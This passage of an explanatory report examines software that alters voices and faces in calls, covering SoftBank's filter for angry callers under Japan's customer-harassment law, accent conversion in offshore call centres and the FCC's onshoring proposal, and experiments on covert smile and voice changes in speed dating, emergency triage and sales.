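The listeners in the experiment also did none of the emotional labour of call-centre work, because they heard recordings and did not have to reply or sound pleasant. In each condition they heard the neutral voice before the aggressive one, which makes the two voices harder to compare. Lee and colleagues called for tests of live software with call-centre workers, and for attention to the customers' side. SoftBank's test involved many more people, but its announcement does not establish that any of them were workers taking real calls.

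### Japan's duty on employers

SoftBank timed its product for a change in Japanese law. Parliament passed the amendment on 4 June 2025, and since 1 October 2026 it has required all employers, even those with only one worker, to take measures against customer harassment (Yamamura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026, *Mandatory Measures Against Customer Harassment*). The law defines such harassment as conduct by customers or others that goes beyond what is socially acceptable, given the nature of the work, and harms the working environment.

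The guidelines on the law from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2026) cover abuse by telephone. Their examples of unacceptable conduct include raising one's voice to intimidate and keeping a worker on the phone for a long time. A complaint made in an acceptable way is not harassment, and neither is a disabled customer's request for the removal of a barrier. However, a demand can count as harassment because of either its content or the way it is made, so a customer with a valid grievance can still commit harassment by shouting it. Anyone judging a case should also consider whether the company's own poor handling provoked the customer.

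*Customer-Harassment Measures Become Mandatory* (Imai, 2026) reports on a survey in Japan by the research company Macromill. More than 80% of respondents counted shouting or an intimidating manner as harassment, but about half feared that companies would treat legitimate complaints as harassment too.

Employers must put ten measures in place. They include a clear policy, somewhere for workers to seek help, prompt investigation, care for those affected and a plan for the worst cases. The ministry's examples of how to respond during an incident are more practical:

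- The worker reports to a manager at once, and the manager takes over if necessary.
- Where possible, nobody deals with the customer alone.
- The company records the exchange, in line with privacy law.
- If the worker has explained the position fully and the demands continue, the worker hangs up after a set time.
- The company calls the police about possible crimes such as threats.

After an incident, the employer must also work to prevent another, if necessary by fixing the product or service problem that led to it.

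Semans notes that employers face no direct fine for failing to adopt the measures. The ministry can advise an employer, then make a formal recommendation, and publicly name the employer if it ignores the recommendation. A fine of up to ¥200,000 (about $1,300) applies only to employers who refuse to give the ministry information or give it false information. Customers have a duty to try to behave, but there is no penalty if they don't.

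The ministry's list is not exhaustive, but it does not include altering the customer's voice. SoftVoice's recordings and warnings fit the guidelines better than its filter does. Buying the filter alone would not meet a company's duty. Even SoftBank's sponsored guide for employers, *Five Points for Companies on Mandatory Customer-Harassment Measures* (2026), tells companies to establish a policy, a consultation system and procedures for incidents.

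The filter could make the duty harder to carry out. Harassment depends partly on manner, so a worker who hears only the softened voice may not realise that a caller is harassing them. An investigator would need the original sound to establish what happened, but SoftBank's announcement does not specify whether the system records the original voice, the softened one or both.

### Whether softening protects the worker

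The case for the filter is that a company cannot stop every customer from shouting, and the shouting hurts its workers, but the company needs only the words to solve the customer's problem. The SoftBank official who spoke to the Yomiuri added that it is often difficult to separate harassment from legitimate complaints, which is probably the best point in the filter's favour. Hanging up on an angry customer requires someone to judge whether the complaint is fair, and a wrong judgement leaves a real problem unheard. A filter lets the complaint through whether or not it is fair.

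The argument depends on tone causing much of the harm. The KAIST results give this some support, since listeners found the aggressive voice more stressful than the neutral one, and flattening it reduced their stress. But much customer abuse involves more than tone. In figures from the ministry's national survey, published by the Shimane Labour Bureau (2026), the most common kind of harassment was persistent conduct, reported by 57.3% of harassed workers. Intimidating conduct followed at 50.2%, and psychological attacks, such as threats and insults, at 33.1%, with many workers reporting more than one kind. A voice filter could make intimidation easier to bear, but it would do little about a customer who calls every day with the same demand, and it would not remove insults. Edwards quotes Christine Stewart, a contractor who handled customer service for Skype and whose callers used an obscene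 word for her and told her she was worthless. She would still have heard those words through SoftVoice.

The filter also does not reduce the number of calls or give workers more time between them. If a worker is exhausted because the centre has too few staff, calmer voices may help a little, but the worker still has to take just as many calls and be pleasant on each one.

A second assumption is that employers will add the filter to other protections rather than replace them with it. Stewart's supervisors told her to stay on the line and calm the caller down herself, and the 2021 ProPublica investigation that Edwards draws on found call-centre workers who were trained never to hang up, however abusive the call. In a workplace like that, a filter might make things worse by giving managers a reason to think that nobody needs to hang up. There is no evidence that SoftVoice has had this effect,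 but employers have an incentive to substitute the filter for breaks, because a break after a bad call takes up working time, while SoftBank presents the filter as having no effect on handling times.

Critics raised a related objection as soon as SoftBank announced the project. One Reddit user, whom Edwards quotes, compared the filter to the nets installed around a Chinese factory making Apple products after workers there jumped from windows. On this view, a company with enough angry callers to damage its workers' health should find out why those callers are angry. The objection is fair as a warning but doesn't show that the filter is useless, because people can keep shouting at staff while a company repairs its billing system. In its guidelines, the ministry asks employers both to protect workers and to fix the cause of the anger.

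The technology site Stuff suggested instead that companies drop customers who regularly abuse staff, or hand them over to an AI system. SoftBank's group already sells a voice agent, X-Ghost, that talks to callers without a human operator. SoftBank (2025) described how its subsidiary Gen-AX was providing a trial version to the credit card company Sumitomo Mitsui Card. Handing abusive calls to such a system would protect workers from them more completely than a filter could. It might also remove some of their jobs, a result that SoftBank contrasts with the purpose of SoftVoice, which it presents as a tool to assist human workers.

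The filter protects workers better if they control it. In interviews by Lee and colleagues, one worker found high voices painful and another found low ones frightening, while others wanted to hear the customer's emotion so that they could respond to it. No single setting would suit all of them, so Lee and colleagues propose letting workers turn the conversion on and off and choose which features of the voice to change. SoftBank's launch announcement doesn't describe any such control for workers, and AdverTimes reports that a manager approves warnings.

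Workers could also have a say before the company buys anything. In its guidelines, the ministry says it is important for employers to involve workers or unions, where necessary, when reviewing their measures. The Japanese Trade Union Confederation, Rengo, wants unions to negotiate for protections beyond the legal minimum. Workers or unions could reasonably ask for the right to switch the filter off, and to end a call whether or not the filter is on.

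### Detecting anger and scoring workers

Workers also have reason to want a say because a company could store a filter's estimate of each caller's anger next to the name of the worker who took the call. SoftBank does not describe using SoftVoice this way, but other systems already both protect workers and observe them.

The Japanese city of Toride (2026) introduced a monitoring system at its advice desks on 1 October, after a three-month trial. It monitors face-to-face conversations for inappropriate words and signs of rising emotion and alerts staff in another room. In the city's demonstration, a demand to see the mayor sets off an alert. The alerts get help to a worker quickly and fit the ministry's advice not to leave people alone with a difficult visitor. The system also keeps records of the consultations and gives managers a live transcript, which lets them follow everything the worker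 says.

In British call centres, similar analysis already affects how companies judge their workers. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. Of the surveyed call-centre workers in telecoms and finance, 81.3% were constantly recorded, typically with sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a conversation is positive or negative. Supervisors used to judge workers on a sample of their calls, but the software can analyse all of them. In principle, this is fairer because one bad call counts for less, and it can reveal problems that many workers need training to handle.

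Some workers saw their scores fall after the software arrived and could not find out why. Managers and developers usually assured them that it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many union representatives doubted this and suspected that the software was sensitive to accents or put neurodivergent workers at a disadvantage. According to the representatives, the scores can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. That figure comes from interviews rather than payroll records, but even a much smaller effect would give workers a strong reason to worry about how software analyses their calls.

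A company that uses software both to soften callers' voices and to score workers' replies could score workers unfairly. If a filter softens a furious customer's voice, the worker may reply in a relaxed, cheerful way that suits what they heard. Scoring software that analyses the original audio may then mark the worker down for missing anger that the company had removed. If the software analyses the softened audio instead, the record will make the worker's day look easier than it was. The company could reduce the first problem by showing workers how angry the original voice was, or by leaving scores from filtered calls out of pay decisions.

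Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. In some call centres this was hard to arrange, and many managers had a limited understanding of how the scoring worked. Employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of this kind of management from December 2027, but Britain has no equivalent law.

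## Changing workers' accents

Call centres use accent conversion on the worker's side of a call, so a customer in Ohio might hear an American accent from a worker in Manila who is speaking as they usually do. The customer hears only the converted voice, while the worker doesn't hear it and so may not know when the software has garbled a word.

### The services and how far they have spread

Sanas is the best-known vendor of accent-changing software. According to its page *Everyone Deserves to be Understood*, the founders started the company at Stanford University in 2020, after a classmate told them he had lost a call-centre job because of bias against his accent.

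| Year | Sanas's claim | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,000 | Call-centre workers in 25 cities using accent conversion daily |
| 2024 | More than 30,000 | Call-centre workers |
| 2025 | More than 750,000 | "Users globally" |

The jump to 750,000 is probably weak evidence of growth in accent conversion. By 2025 Sanas also offered noise cancellation, speech enhancement and translation, and it does not say how many of the 750,000 use accent conversion. The largest figure it has tied specifically to accents is more than 30,000 workers in India and the Philippines, which Sanas executive Anant Singh gave in BusinessWorld's *AI accent tech to improve BPO service delivery*.

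Teleperformance, the world's biggest call-centre operator, uses Sanas's software on the voices of its Indian workers. Its deputy chief executive, Thomas Mackenbrock, said in an interview quoted in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application* that the software works "with zero latency", makes customers more satisfied and shortens calls. Every live converter adds some delay, so the latency cannot literally be zero. Teleperformance invested in Sanas in 2025, so it has a financial interest in the product's reputation.

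Several of Sanas's rivals sell similar tools. Krisp, which began selling accent conversion alongside noise cancellation, appointed a manager for the Philippines in December 2026, according to Gadgets Magazine's *KRISP NAMES VIKRANT SINGH AS PHILIPPINES COUNTRY MANAGER* (2026). Omind markets an "Accent Harmonizer" to Philippine call centres. Sanas (2026) opened its platform to developers and small businesses in June, and the network supplier Mavenir is building Sanas's tools into mobile phone networks.

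The public claims about satisfaction and call times come from companies that make or use the software, and none comes with an independent trial. Omind's sales page *Accent Harmonizer for Philippine BPOs Reducing Cross-Accent Friction in Customer Calls* describes a reasonable test, in which a buyer tries the software on live calls with ordinary workers, not only the best ones, and compares how often people ask each other to repeat something with the rate in a control group. Such a test would also show whether commercial products damage words, as the research system PHONOS did.

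At least some versions let the speaker turn the conversion on and off. In *The AI startup erasing call center worker accents*, Chan (2022) describes a call with a man in Bangalore who began in an Indian accent, announced that he had enabled the software, and then sounded just like Chan's friends in Brooklyn. Chan noticed a hint of processing only after several more sentences. But the switch gives workers little control if their employer forbids them to use it, and vendors' marketing focuses more on what the software does than on who controls it.

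### Difficulty in understanding, and prejudice

A customer may struggle to understand an unfamiliar accent, or may understand it but dislike or distrust the speaker. In an interview with Contact Center Pipeline (2026), Sanas's chief executive, Sharath Keshava Narayana, argued that customers react less to accents themselves than to the effort of understanding and being understood. But according to the summary of his SlatorPod interview, *Real-Time Speech AI and Accent Translation with Sanas CEO Sharath Narayana*, he also credits the software with reducing mistrust between workers and customers.

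In the best-known experiment on accents and trust, *Why Don't We Believe Non-Native Speakers?* (2010), Lev-Ari and Keysar asked people in the United States to judge whether trivia statements were true, such as that a giraffe can go longer without water than a camel. The listeners knew that the speakers were reading out statements they had been given, so there was no reason to doubt the speakers' knowledge. On a 14-centimetre line from false to true, the average rating was about 7.5 for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that people partly mistake the effort of listening for a sign that a statement is false. When they warned a second group about this, the listeners corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

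Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed results. *Foreign Accent Does Not Influence Cognitive Judgments* (Souza and Markman, 2013) reported no effect, and *The Impact of Foreign Accent on Credibility* (Stocker, 2017) reported no clear effect among Swiss listeners. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) did find a bias among British listeners judging Polish-accented speech, but it was smaller in people who had listened to Polish accents beforehand. The original difference was small, so the effect may be real but weak, or it may depend on how hard the accent is for the listeners to understand. Judging trivia is also a poor substitute for a call about a disputed bill, in which the customer has something to lose.

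Other research suggests that a strong accent is not always hard to understand. In *Foreign Accent, Comprehensibility, and Intelligibility in the Speech of Second Language Learners*, Munro and Derwing (1995) asked English speakers to write down what Mandarin speakers said in English. The listeners often got every word right but still rated the accent as strong. So even if a vendor shows that its software makes a voice sound less foreign, customers may not understand it any better.

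Listeners' expectations also affect how well they understand speech. Rubin (1992) played American students a lecture by a native English speaker, accompanied by a photograph of either a white or an Asian woman. Students who saw the Asian woman did worse on a test of what they had heard, although the recording was the same. Many people interpret this as prejudice making listeners less willing to understand. But in *Social Expectation Improves Speech Perception in Noise* (McGowan, 2015), listeners transcribed Chinese-accented English more accurately when they saw a Chinese face than when they saw a white one. This suggests that a mismatch between face and voice makes listening harder even without hostility. Under either explanation, a customer who sincerely reports a "language barrier" may not be describing the worker's speech accurately.

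If customers cannot understand the worker, accent conversion serves the purpose of the call, and a company can check whether it works by counting misunderstandings. Clearer phone lines, slower speech, or a written follow-up could also help. Customers who understand the worker but look down on them have no comparable claim to a different voice. In that case, conversion is justified only if it protects the worker, which a company can check by measuring abuse and stress.

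### The dispute, premise by premise

Defenders argue that customers mistreat workers because of their accents. This is plausible, and complaints to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and cable companies, contain examples of open hostility. One customer, quoted in the FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), disliked speaking to customer service in foreign countries and was annoyed that "the foreigners" would not transfer the call. Other complaints are about different problems. A customer of the internet provider Brightspeed objected that workers were reading from a script and were no real help, which changing their accents would not have fixed.

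Accent conversion may not prevent customers from abusing workers. Weekly Voice's *Telus Faces Scrutiny Over Artificial Intelligence Tool That Changes Call Centre Accents* reports that some companies present these tools as a protection against harassment, but a count of abusive calls before and after their introduction would be much better evidence than the companies' word. Customers can also work out a worker's location from an unfamiliar idiom or a delay on the line, and those who feel tricked may be angrier than if they had known from the start.

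The claim about accent training is stronger. Call centres have long taught workers to sound more American or British. Narayana says this training can take months and pressures people to change how they naturally speak. Krisp's chief executive, Davit Baghdasaryan, says in CX Today's *Teleperformance Uses AI to Neutralize Indian Call Center Agent Accents* that many workers find it stressful. Both men sell accent-changing software, but it is hard to dispute that running it takes less effort than monitoring one's own pronunciation for eight hours. The benefit depends on the employer dropping the training, though, and a company could keep it and add the software.

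Defenders also argue that accent conversion opens up jobs. Singh says employers often hired, fired or promoted people solely because of their accents. If so, software that makes accents irrelevant should help good workers whom employers used to reject. The software may also move jobs between countries. The FCC estimates that customer service workers earn $5,115 a year in the Philippines and $2,904 in India, against $46,372 in the United States, so one American salary would pay about nine Filipino workers. If the software makes customers more willing to accept foreign call centres, companies have more reason to use them, which is good for job applicants in Manila but bad for workers in Toronto.

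The new jobs are not secure either. *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a newer Sanas product in which AI conducts the calls and one person supervises up to four at once. A call centre that adopted it could need far fewer people, regardless of their accents.

Critics say that accent conversion gives in to prejudice. Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, asked in an interview with Global News whether companies would do the same for an accent from Australia or the United Kingdom. If they would not, she thought, the practice looked discriminatory. Some British accents are hard for North Americans to follow, so if companies convert Indian accents but not Glaswegian ones, difficulty in understanding is probably not their only reason.

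Still, accommodating prejudice can be right for the person who faces it. A worker who takes 60 calls a day has no duty to educate every caller, and would keep hearing insults if they refused the software on principle. The charge of accommodating prejudice applies better to the company, which could warn abusive customers or end their calls, but changes the worker's voice instead because that costs less and keeps the customer.

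Critics also say that accent conversion pressures workers to hide who they are. The Conversation reports their view that the technology erases differences, identity markers and cultures. Narayana says Sanas did not design it to erase identity, and workers do keep speaking in their own accents, since only the customer hears the converted voice. In that respect the software intrudes less than accent training, which aims to change the worker's own speech. But training was slow and expensive, while companies can apply software to everyone at once. *Lost in Translation*, an article from the call-centre training organisation ICMI, asks whose clarity the software serves, and objects to the industry's term "accent neutralization" because it sounds like neutralising a threat.

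Some experimental evidence supports the criticism that accent conversion leaves bias intact. If hearing Polish accents makes British listeners trust speakers with those accents more, then software that removes accents from millions of calls also removes a chance for customers to get used to them. It could even leave customers less tolerant of accented people they meet elsewhere, such as a doctor or a neighbour. However, this is a guess about a large social effect based on a short laboratory exercise, and hearing an accent during a tense call about a refund may not build trust.

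Much of this dispute concerns workers' feelings, but most of the people describing those feelings are executives or academics in other countries. The labour groups on record tend to talk about other things, such as labour rights and pay. In a report by Context, the leader of BIEN, a Philippine association of outsourcing workers, wanted any retraining for AI to come with better labour rights. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US union, has cited a 2017 study in which Philippine workers on AT&T's calls earned between $1.60 and $2.05 an hour. Workers on that wage may care more about sharing in the money the software makes than about whether it changes their accents.

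### Who chooses, and whose accent changes

The defenders' case is strongest for a worker in Bangalore, say, who can turn the conversion on or off for each call and loses nothing by leaving it off. She can use it with a hostile caller and speak in her own accent to a friendly one, and critics who object on behalf of her identity would be overriding her own judgement about it. The wider bias remains, but it is unfair to make her responsible for that. It is hard to ensure that she loses nothing, though. If her colleagues use the software and finish their calls faster, her statistics will look worse, and she may gradually come to be expected to use it too.

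When the employer requires the software, it may still make callers less abusive, but its use can no longer be defended as respecting the worker's wishes. *Accent Neutralization in BPO*, a blog post by the outsourcing company DATAMARK, warns that a blanket mandate implies that workers' voices are not good enough, while an optional tool removes a barrier for them. A mandate is hardest to defend where the only evidence is that customers prefer another accent, and easiest where customers demonstrably misunderstand something important, such as the dose of a medicine. Even then, the employer would need to show that the software reduces those mistakes, because conversion can introduce new ones.

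The software could also convert a Texan customer's accent into one that a worker in Bangalore finds easier to understand. The arguments about abuse, training and jobs mostly don't apply here, because this conversion doesn't shield the worker from the customer's prejudice. But the argument that conversion makes speech easier to understand is as strong as it was for the worker's accent. Narayana says that customers and workers struggle to understand each other. A company that cares about clarity should therefore be interested in converting both accents, and one that converts only its workers' accents is probably also responding to what customers like.

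Critics can also use the reversed case. Many customers would object if they learned that a company had been "neutralising" their accents, and it is hard to explain why workers should mind less. A conversion error would also affect the person who needs help, for instance if the worker hears the wrong account number. But the worker would have no reason to think less of the customer, so the complaint about giving in to prejudice is much weaker.

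### What callers believe about location

A customer who hears an American accent will usually assume that the worker is in the United States. That assumption was reasonable, though not certain, since some Americans work abroad. Accent conversion makes it unreliable, even if nobody lies about where the worker is. The man in Chan's demonstration said he was in Bangalore before he switched accents. A customer who heard only the converted voice would have had little reason to suspect that he was in India.

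Canadian unions have made this their main objection. On 30 April 2026, the Canadian Telecommunications Workers' Alliance, whose member unions represent more than 32,000 workers, told a parliamentary committee that at least one large phone company was masking the accents of workers overseas. Roch LeBlanc of the union Unifor said this could "mislead Canadians" into thinking they were talking to someone in Canada, according to CKOM. LeBlanc did not name the company. Rogers and Bell denied using such software, and Telus did not respond to Global News. Telus's subsidiary Telus Digital has advertised a tool to "soften accents", but Reevely (2026) could not get Telus to confirm whether it uses the tool itself. A local president of the United Steelworkers said he knew of Telus using it internally, between Canadian and overseas workers.

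The unions have an interest in customers knowing that a call centre is abroad, because those customers may press the company to move it back, which could protect members' jobs. That interest does not make the point about false beliefs wrong. Customers can care about location for reasons unrelated to prejudice, such as which country's law protects their data.

### The FCC's proposal on foreign call centres

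The FCC voted unanimously on 26 March 2026 to seek comments on rules for foreign call centres. The rules would cover phone, mobile, cable and satellite television companies, including the internet service that they or their affiliates sell. Banks, airlines and shops would not be affected. Three of the proposals bear directly on accents and location:

- **English proficiency.** Workers abroad would have to be proficient in spoken and written "American Standard English", which the FCC describes as the formal English of American schools and business.
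- **Disclosure of location.** At the start of each call, the company would have to tell the customer that the worker is outside the United States. The FCC asks whether it should also have to name the country.
- **Transfer.** The customer could ask for a worker in the United States, and would wait no longer than someone whose call went there directly.

The FCC also proposes capping the share of calls that workers abroad may handle, possibly at 30%. Workers in the United States would have to take any calls involving passwords, bank details and similar information.

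Neither the proposed rules nor the FCC's discussion of language and disclosure mentions accent conversion. The FCC says it is not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically, though it asks how AI might feature in alternative approaches. Under the proposal, a company could keep converting its workers' accents, but each worker's call would have to begin with a disclosure of the worker's location, which the converted accent might otherwise conceal. The rules would not require the company to tell customers that the voice had been altered.

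The language rule is less clear. Proficiency differs from accent, so a fluent speaker with a strong Indian accent should pass a test of grammar and comprehension. But the FCC has not chosen a test, and it also complains of "regional pronunciations" that make calls difficult to understand. If the test judged pronunciation, companies might ask to use accent conversion to pass it. Software could not supply the other things the FCC wants workers to understand, such as idioms, tone and American expectations of service.

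Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026) reports that industry groups dispute the FCC's legal authority, and that the satellite company EchoStar says its foreign call centres score about as well with customers as its domestic ones. According to National Law Review, the wireless industry estimates its costs at more than $6.3 billion initially and at least $1.8 billion a year after that. Although the CWA wants call-centre jobs in the United States, it called the English requirement a "xenophobic strawman" and blamed poor service on working conditions. Narayana, whose company sells to the call centres the rules would shrink, says in Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative* that clear communication matters more than where a worker is, and that the added cost would push companies towards automation.

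The proposal is not law. The period for reply comments ended on 29 June 2026, and the FCC appears not to have held a final vote by early December. A separate FCC proposal from October 2025, described by Contact Center Pipeline, would make customers' phones display a mark when a call comes from abroad. It would also cover calls from other industries, and customers would know the worker was abroad before the worker spoke.

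## Adding warmth or authority to a voice or face

Software can also make a speaker seem warmer or more authoritative. These changes are usually slight, since a listener who noticed an artificial smile would probably distrust it. A few experiments have tested whether unnoticed changes still affect what people feel and decide.

### Smiles on a speed date

In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (2024), Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues arranged four-minute video dates between 31 single heterosexual people with an average age of 22. They planned four dates for each person, but one absence left a total of 60 dates. Software tracked both faces and made them look slightly more or less smiling, whatever the person's real expression. It increased both people's smiles on one date, reduced both on another, and increased one while reducing the other on the remaining two.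 People saw their partner's altered face but not their own.

Participants rated each partner from a photograph before the date and again afterwards. They thought a partner liked them more when the software had increased that partner's smile. They were most attracted to each other when it had increased both smiles, and clearly less attracted when it had increased only one. They also rated conversations as better when the software had changed both faces in the same direction, even if it had reduced both smiles. Nobody realised that the smiles were being altered, and ratings of how much the partner smiled did not change significantly.

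People's feelings therefore depended partly on a change to their own face that only their partner could see, so the effect must have reached them through something the partner did. Arias-Sarah and colleagues found no evidence that people copied the artificial smiles, which would have been the obvious explanation. But men spoke with higher formants when they talked to a woman whose smile the software had increased.

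The researchers also measured synchrony, or how closely two people's real expressions of happiness rise and fall together. Synchrony was highest when the software had lowered both smiles, even though those dates were not the most successful and earlier studies had linked synchrony to cooperation and well-being. The correlation between the two faces was 0.12 lower when the software had raised both smiles. Altering the women's smiles accounted for the difference, while altering the men's had no clear effect. Arias-Sarah and colleagues suggest that people who saw a less friendly face tried harder to build rapport, but they proposed this after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

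The sample was small. The researchers estimated that they needed 33 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). The differences in attraction were just over that size, so the study could only barely detect them. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because a lower estimate would not have reached significance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an unnoticed smile can affect attraction, but it does not reliably measure the size of the effect.

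The study also included no dates with unaltered faces, so it can show that raised smiles worked better than mismatched ones, but not that a filter makes people more attractive than they are without it. The outcome was a stated wish to meet again, which takes less commitment than actually meeting. The researchers told all the participants about the filters afterwards, according to the University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024). That title overstates the result, because the study did not test whether a filter changes which of two people someone prefers.

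### Hearing one's own voice changed

Unnoticed changes to a voice can also affect the speaker who hears it. *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports the reading-aloud experiment with DAVID in which only 14% of people noticed anything odd. The readers' reported moods moved in the same direction as their altered voices, and their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, changed too. Costa and colleagues give a lower figure, three people out of 109, which may include only those who realised that somebody had altered their voice.

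Goupil and colleagues then made the change easier to notice by switching its direction during the session. They asked 48 people to describe aloud how they would feel in 36 situations, such as receiving good or bad news, while software made their voices sound happier or sadder, or left them unchanged. Seventeen people noticed the changes. The other 31 said they would feel more positive when they heard the happier voice than when they heard their ordinary one, by 0.16 standard deviations. The sadder voice did not make them feel worse, but it made them less sure of their feelings. Neither effect was significant among those who noticed.

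Some people who reported nothing odd still shifted their pitch, usually in the direction that counteracted the software. The effects disappeared for them too, which suggests that part of the speech system can reject a false voice without the speaker noticing.

In the political debates run by Costa and colleagues, the deeper voice had an effect even though everyone noticed it, which does not fit this pattern. The debaters' feeling of power averaged 10.3 with the deeper voice and 7.7 with their own, on a scale from −11 to 19. Their positive and negative emotions did not change. Feeling strong may work differently from feeling happy, or people who hear themselves with a deeper voice may expect to feel stronger.

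In the experiment with arguing couples, Costa and colleagues also found a sign that calm can spread. When one partner heard a calmer version of their own voice, one heart-rate measure of stress fell in both partners. The other five heart measures did not change, so this may be chance. If the effect is real, a company could calm an angry call by making its worker's voice sound calmer only in the worker's own headphones, without altering either voice on the line.

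### A deeper voice on an emergency call

The strongest evidence about how such changes affect decisions comes from medicine. In *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance*, Boidron, Boudenia and colleagues (2016) built a simulator of an emergency call centre and tested 34 doctors and 50 operators without medical training, all of whom handled emergency calls at a hospital in Dijon, France.

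Each participant took one call from a father whose two-year-old had just had a convulsion brought on by fever. The convulsion had stopped and the child seemed well. An actor had recorded 78 sentences as the father, and an experimenter chose which one to play in reply to each question. Some participants heard the recordings lowered by one semitone and others heard the same recordings raised by one semitone, with matching changes to the formants to suggest a larger or smaller man. (The paper is inconsistent about which way the formants moved, but participants rated the man with the lowered voice as physically stronger.) Three other doctors had reviewed the case beforehand and judged that it did not need an emergency ambulance.

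| Who took the call | Father's voice | Sent a high-priority vehicle | Average urgency rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Lowered | 88% | 8.4 |
| Doctors | Raised | 41% | 6.7 |
| Operators | Lowered | 29% | 9.3 |
| Operators | Raised | 25% | 8.9 |

Doctors also spent about 40% longer on the call when the voice was deeper. The percentages and the published test statistic match 15 of 17 doctors in one group and 7 of 17 in the other, a difference of eight doctors. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.004), but this was one experiment with one actor and one medical case. Because the software altered both voices, it is unclear whether the deeper voice helped or the higher one hurt.

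Guerouaou and colleagues later described the doctors as attributing their decisions to the medical situation rather than the voice, but the original paper contains no such explanations. Boidron and colleagues asked the doctors to rate the urgency of the case, and those who had heard the deeper voice rated it as more urgent. That fits the idea that the voice made the child's condition seem more serious. But the doctors gave these ratings after choosing a vehicle, so some may have been justifying their choice.

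Surprisingly, medical training did not protect the doctors. Boidron and colleagues suggest that doctors expect that they or a colleague will treat the patient, which gives them more reason to avoid conflict with the caller or to err on the side of sending help, but they did not test this explanation. They analysed doctors and operators separately, so the evidence that the voice affected doctors is stronger than the evidence that it affected doctors more than operators.

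### The Alta Voce sales trials

The company Alta Voce has used this kind of software in real sales calls. It grew out of ACTIVATE, a project funded by the European Research Council that ran from September 2020 to February 2022. According to *The technology making voice calls more cheerful*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the project tested its software with over 2,000 workers at 15 call-centre sites in countries including Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands. One test compared calls with and without the software and found that it raised sales per hour by 3% to 6%.

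An artificial smile could plausibly have this effect by making the listener smile too. In an experiment described in Discover's *You can hear a smile when you do you'll smile back*, 35 volunteers wore electrodes on their faces while listening to sentences with software-made smiles, and they tended to smile in response. Smiling customers may be easier to sell to, though the experiment did not involve buying anything.

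The call-centre company Concentrix merged with Webhelp, one of the project's partners, in 2023. Its *How can tone of voice impact your sales rate or CSAT?* says the 3% to 6% came from campaigns in which workers phoned people to sell pay television. It also reports that the share of calls that led to a sale rose by 8% to 30% for an internet provider, and that satisfaction rose by 8% among people who rang a telecoms company for help. Concentrix says the change in the worker's voice is hardly noticeable to customers.

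Neither account gives the number of calls, a margin of error or the method of dividing workers or calls between the two conditions, and no full report of the trials appears to be public. These details matter because sales vary a lot by chance. Even if sales were independent random events, a company would need about 6,300 sales with the software and 6,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise. Differences between workers would increase that number. The project's 2,000 workers could have made enough sales, but they were spread across all the sites, and the pay-television test may have been much smaller.

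Concentrix may also have reported its results selectively. It lists three results, while CORDIS's *Augmenting the Value of Conversations with Voice Transformations*, the project's official summary, reports 15 tests. The rest may have shown smaller gains or none. Because the software ran on the workers' own computers, they may also have known when it was on and tried harder.

The people who reported success had a stake in it. Marco Liuni and Jean-Julien Aucouturier, who speak for the project in the CORDIS article, co-founded Alta Voce. The project's summary calls the technology "ripe for massive adoption" and says the company is looking for investors. Gust's *Alta Voce*, a company profile on a site for start-ups and investors, advertises up to 10% more sales per hour.

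Aucouturier also co-wrote the speed-dating study and, before the company existed, the two 2016 studies of emergency calls and of people's own voices. In the speed-dating paper, Arias-Sarah and colleagues declared no competing interest, although Aucouturier had by then co-founded the company, which sells similar technology. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and public research councils funded the study. But much of the evidence on unnoticed changes to smiles and voices comes from one network of researchers, and even Costa and colleagues used its software. A larger, independent repeat of the dating or emergency-call experiment would add more than another result from a vendor.

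### Pleasing a listener and steering a decision

A warmer voice can please listeners without harming them. According to Concentrix, people who rang the telecoms company for help were more satisfied. If the worker solved their problem as well as before, they just had a more pleasant call. The warmth would harm them if it made them content with a wrong answer they would otherwise have challenged.

Sales calls are harder to judge. If the pay-television figures are right, the extra customers are people who would have said no to the worker's ordinary voice. Some may have wanted the channels but found a tired voice off-putting, so they benefited from the software. Others may now be paying for something they do not want. Both groups count as successes when the measure is sales per hour, which is unsurprising in a project that, according to IRCAM, aimed to identify conversation outcomes "that have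 market value".

Cancellation rates would help tell these customers apart. Suppose 10 out of every 100 ordinary customers cancel within a few months, and the software brings in 5 more sales. If the new customers are like the others, the cancellation rate stays at 10%. If all 5 cancel, it rises to 15 out of 105, or about 14%. Neither Concentrix nor CORDIS gives cancellation rates.

It also matters which part of the software increased sales. The test that CORDIS describes covered both an added smile and a change that made speech easier to understand. Customers who hear the price and contract terms more clearly can make a better decision, but an added smile gives them no information about either. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) shows that a voice can influence choices directly. In its experiments, synthetic Mandarin voices that emphasised an option made people more likely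 to select it, both when shopping and when answering questions. The effect may differ for a real worker with a slightly altered voice.

Doctors handling the emergency call wanted to send ambulances where patients most needed them, but most of those who heard the deeper voice sent a high-priority vehicle to a child who did not need one. The mistake does the doctor little harm, but another patient may wait longer. To detect this harm, a hospital would have to compare what the doctors sent with what the patient needed. Asking doctors whether they were happy with the call would not reveal it, because the case had seemed urgent to them.

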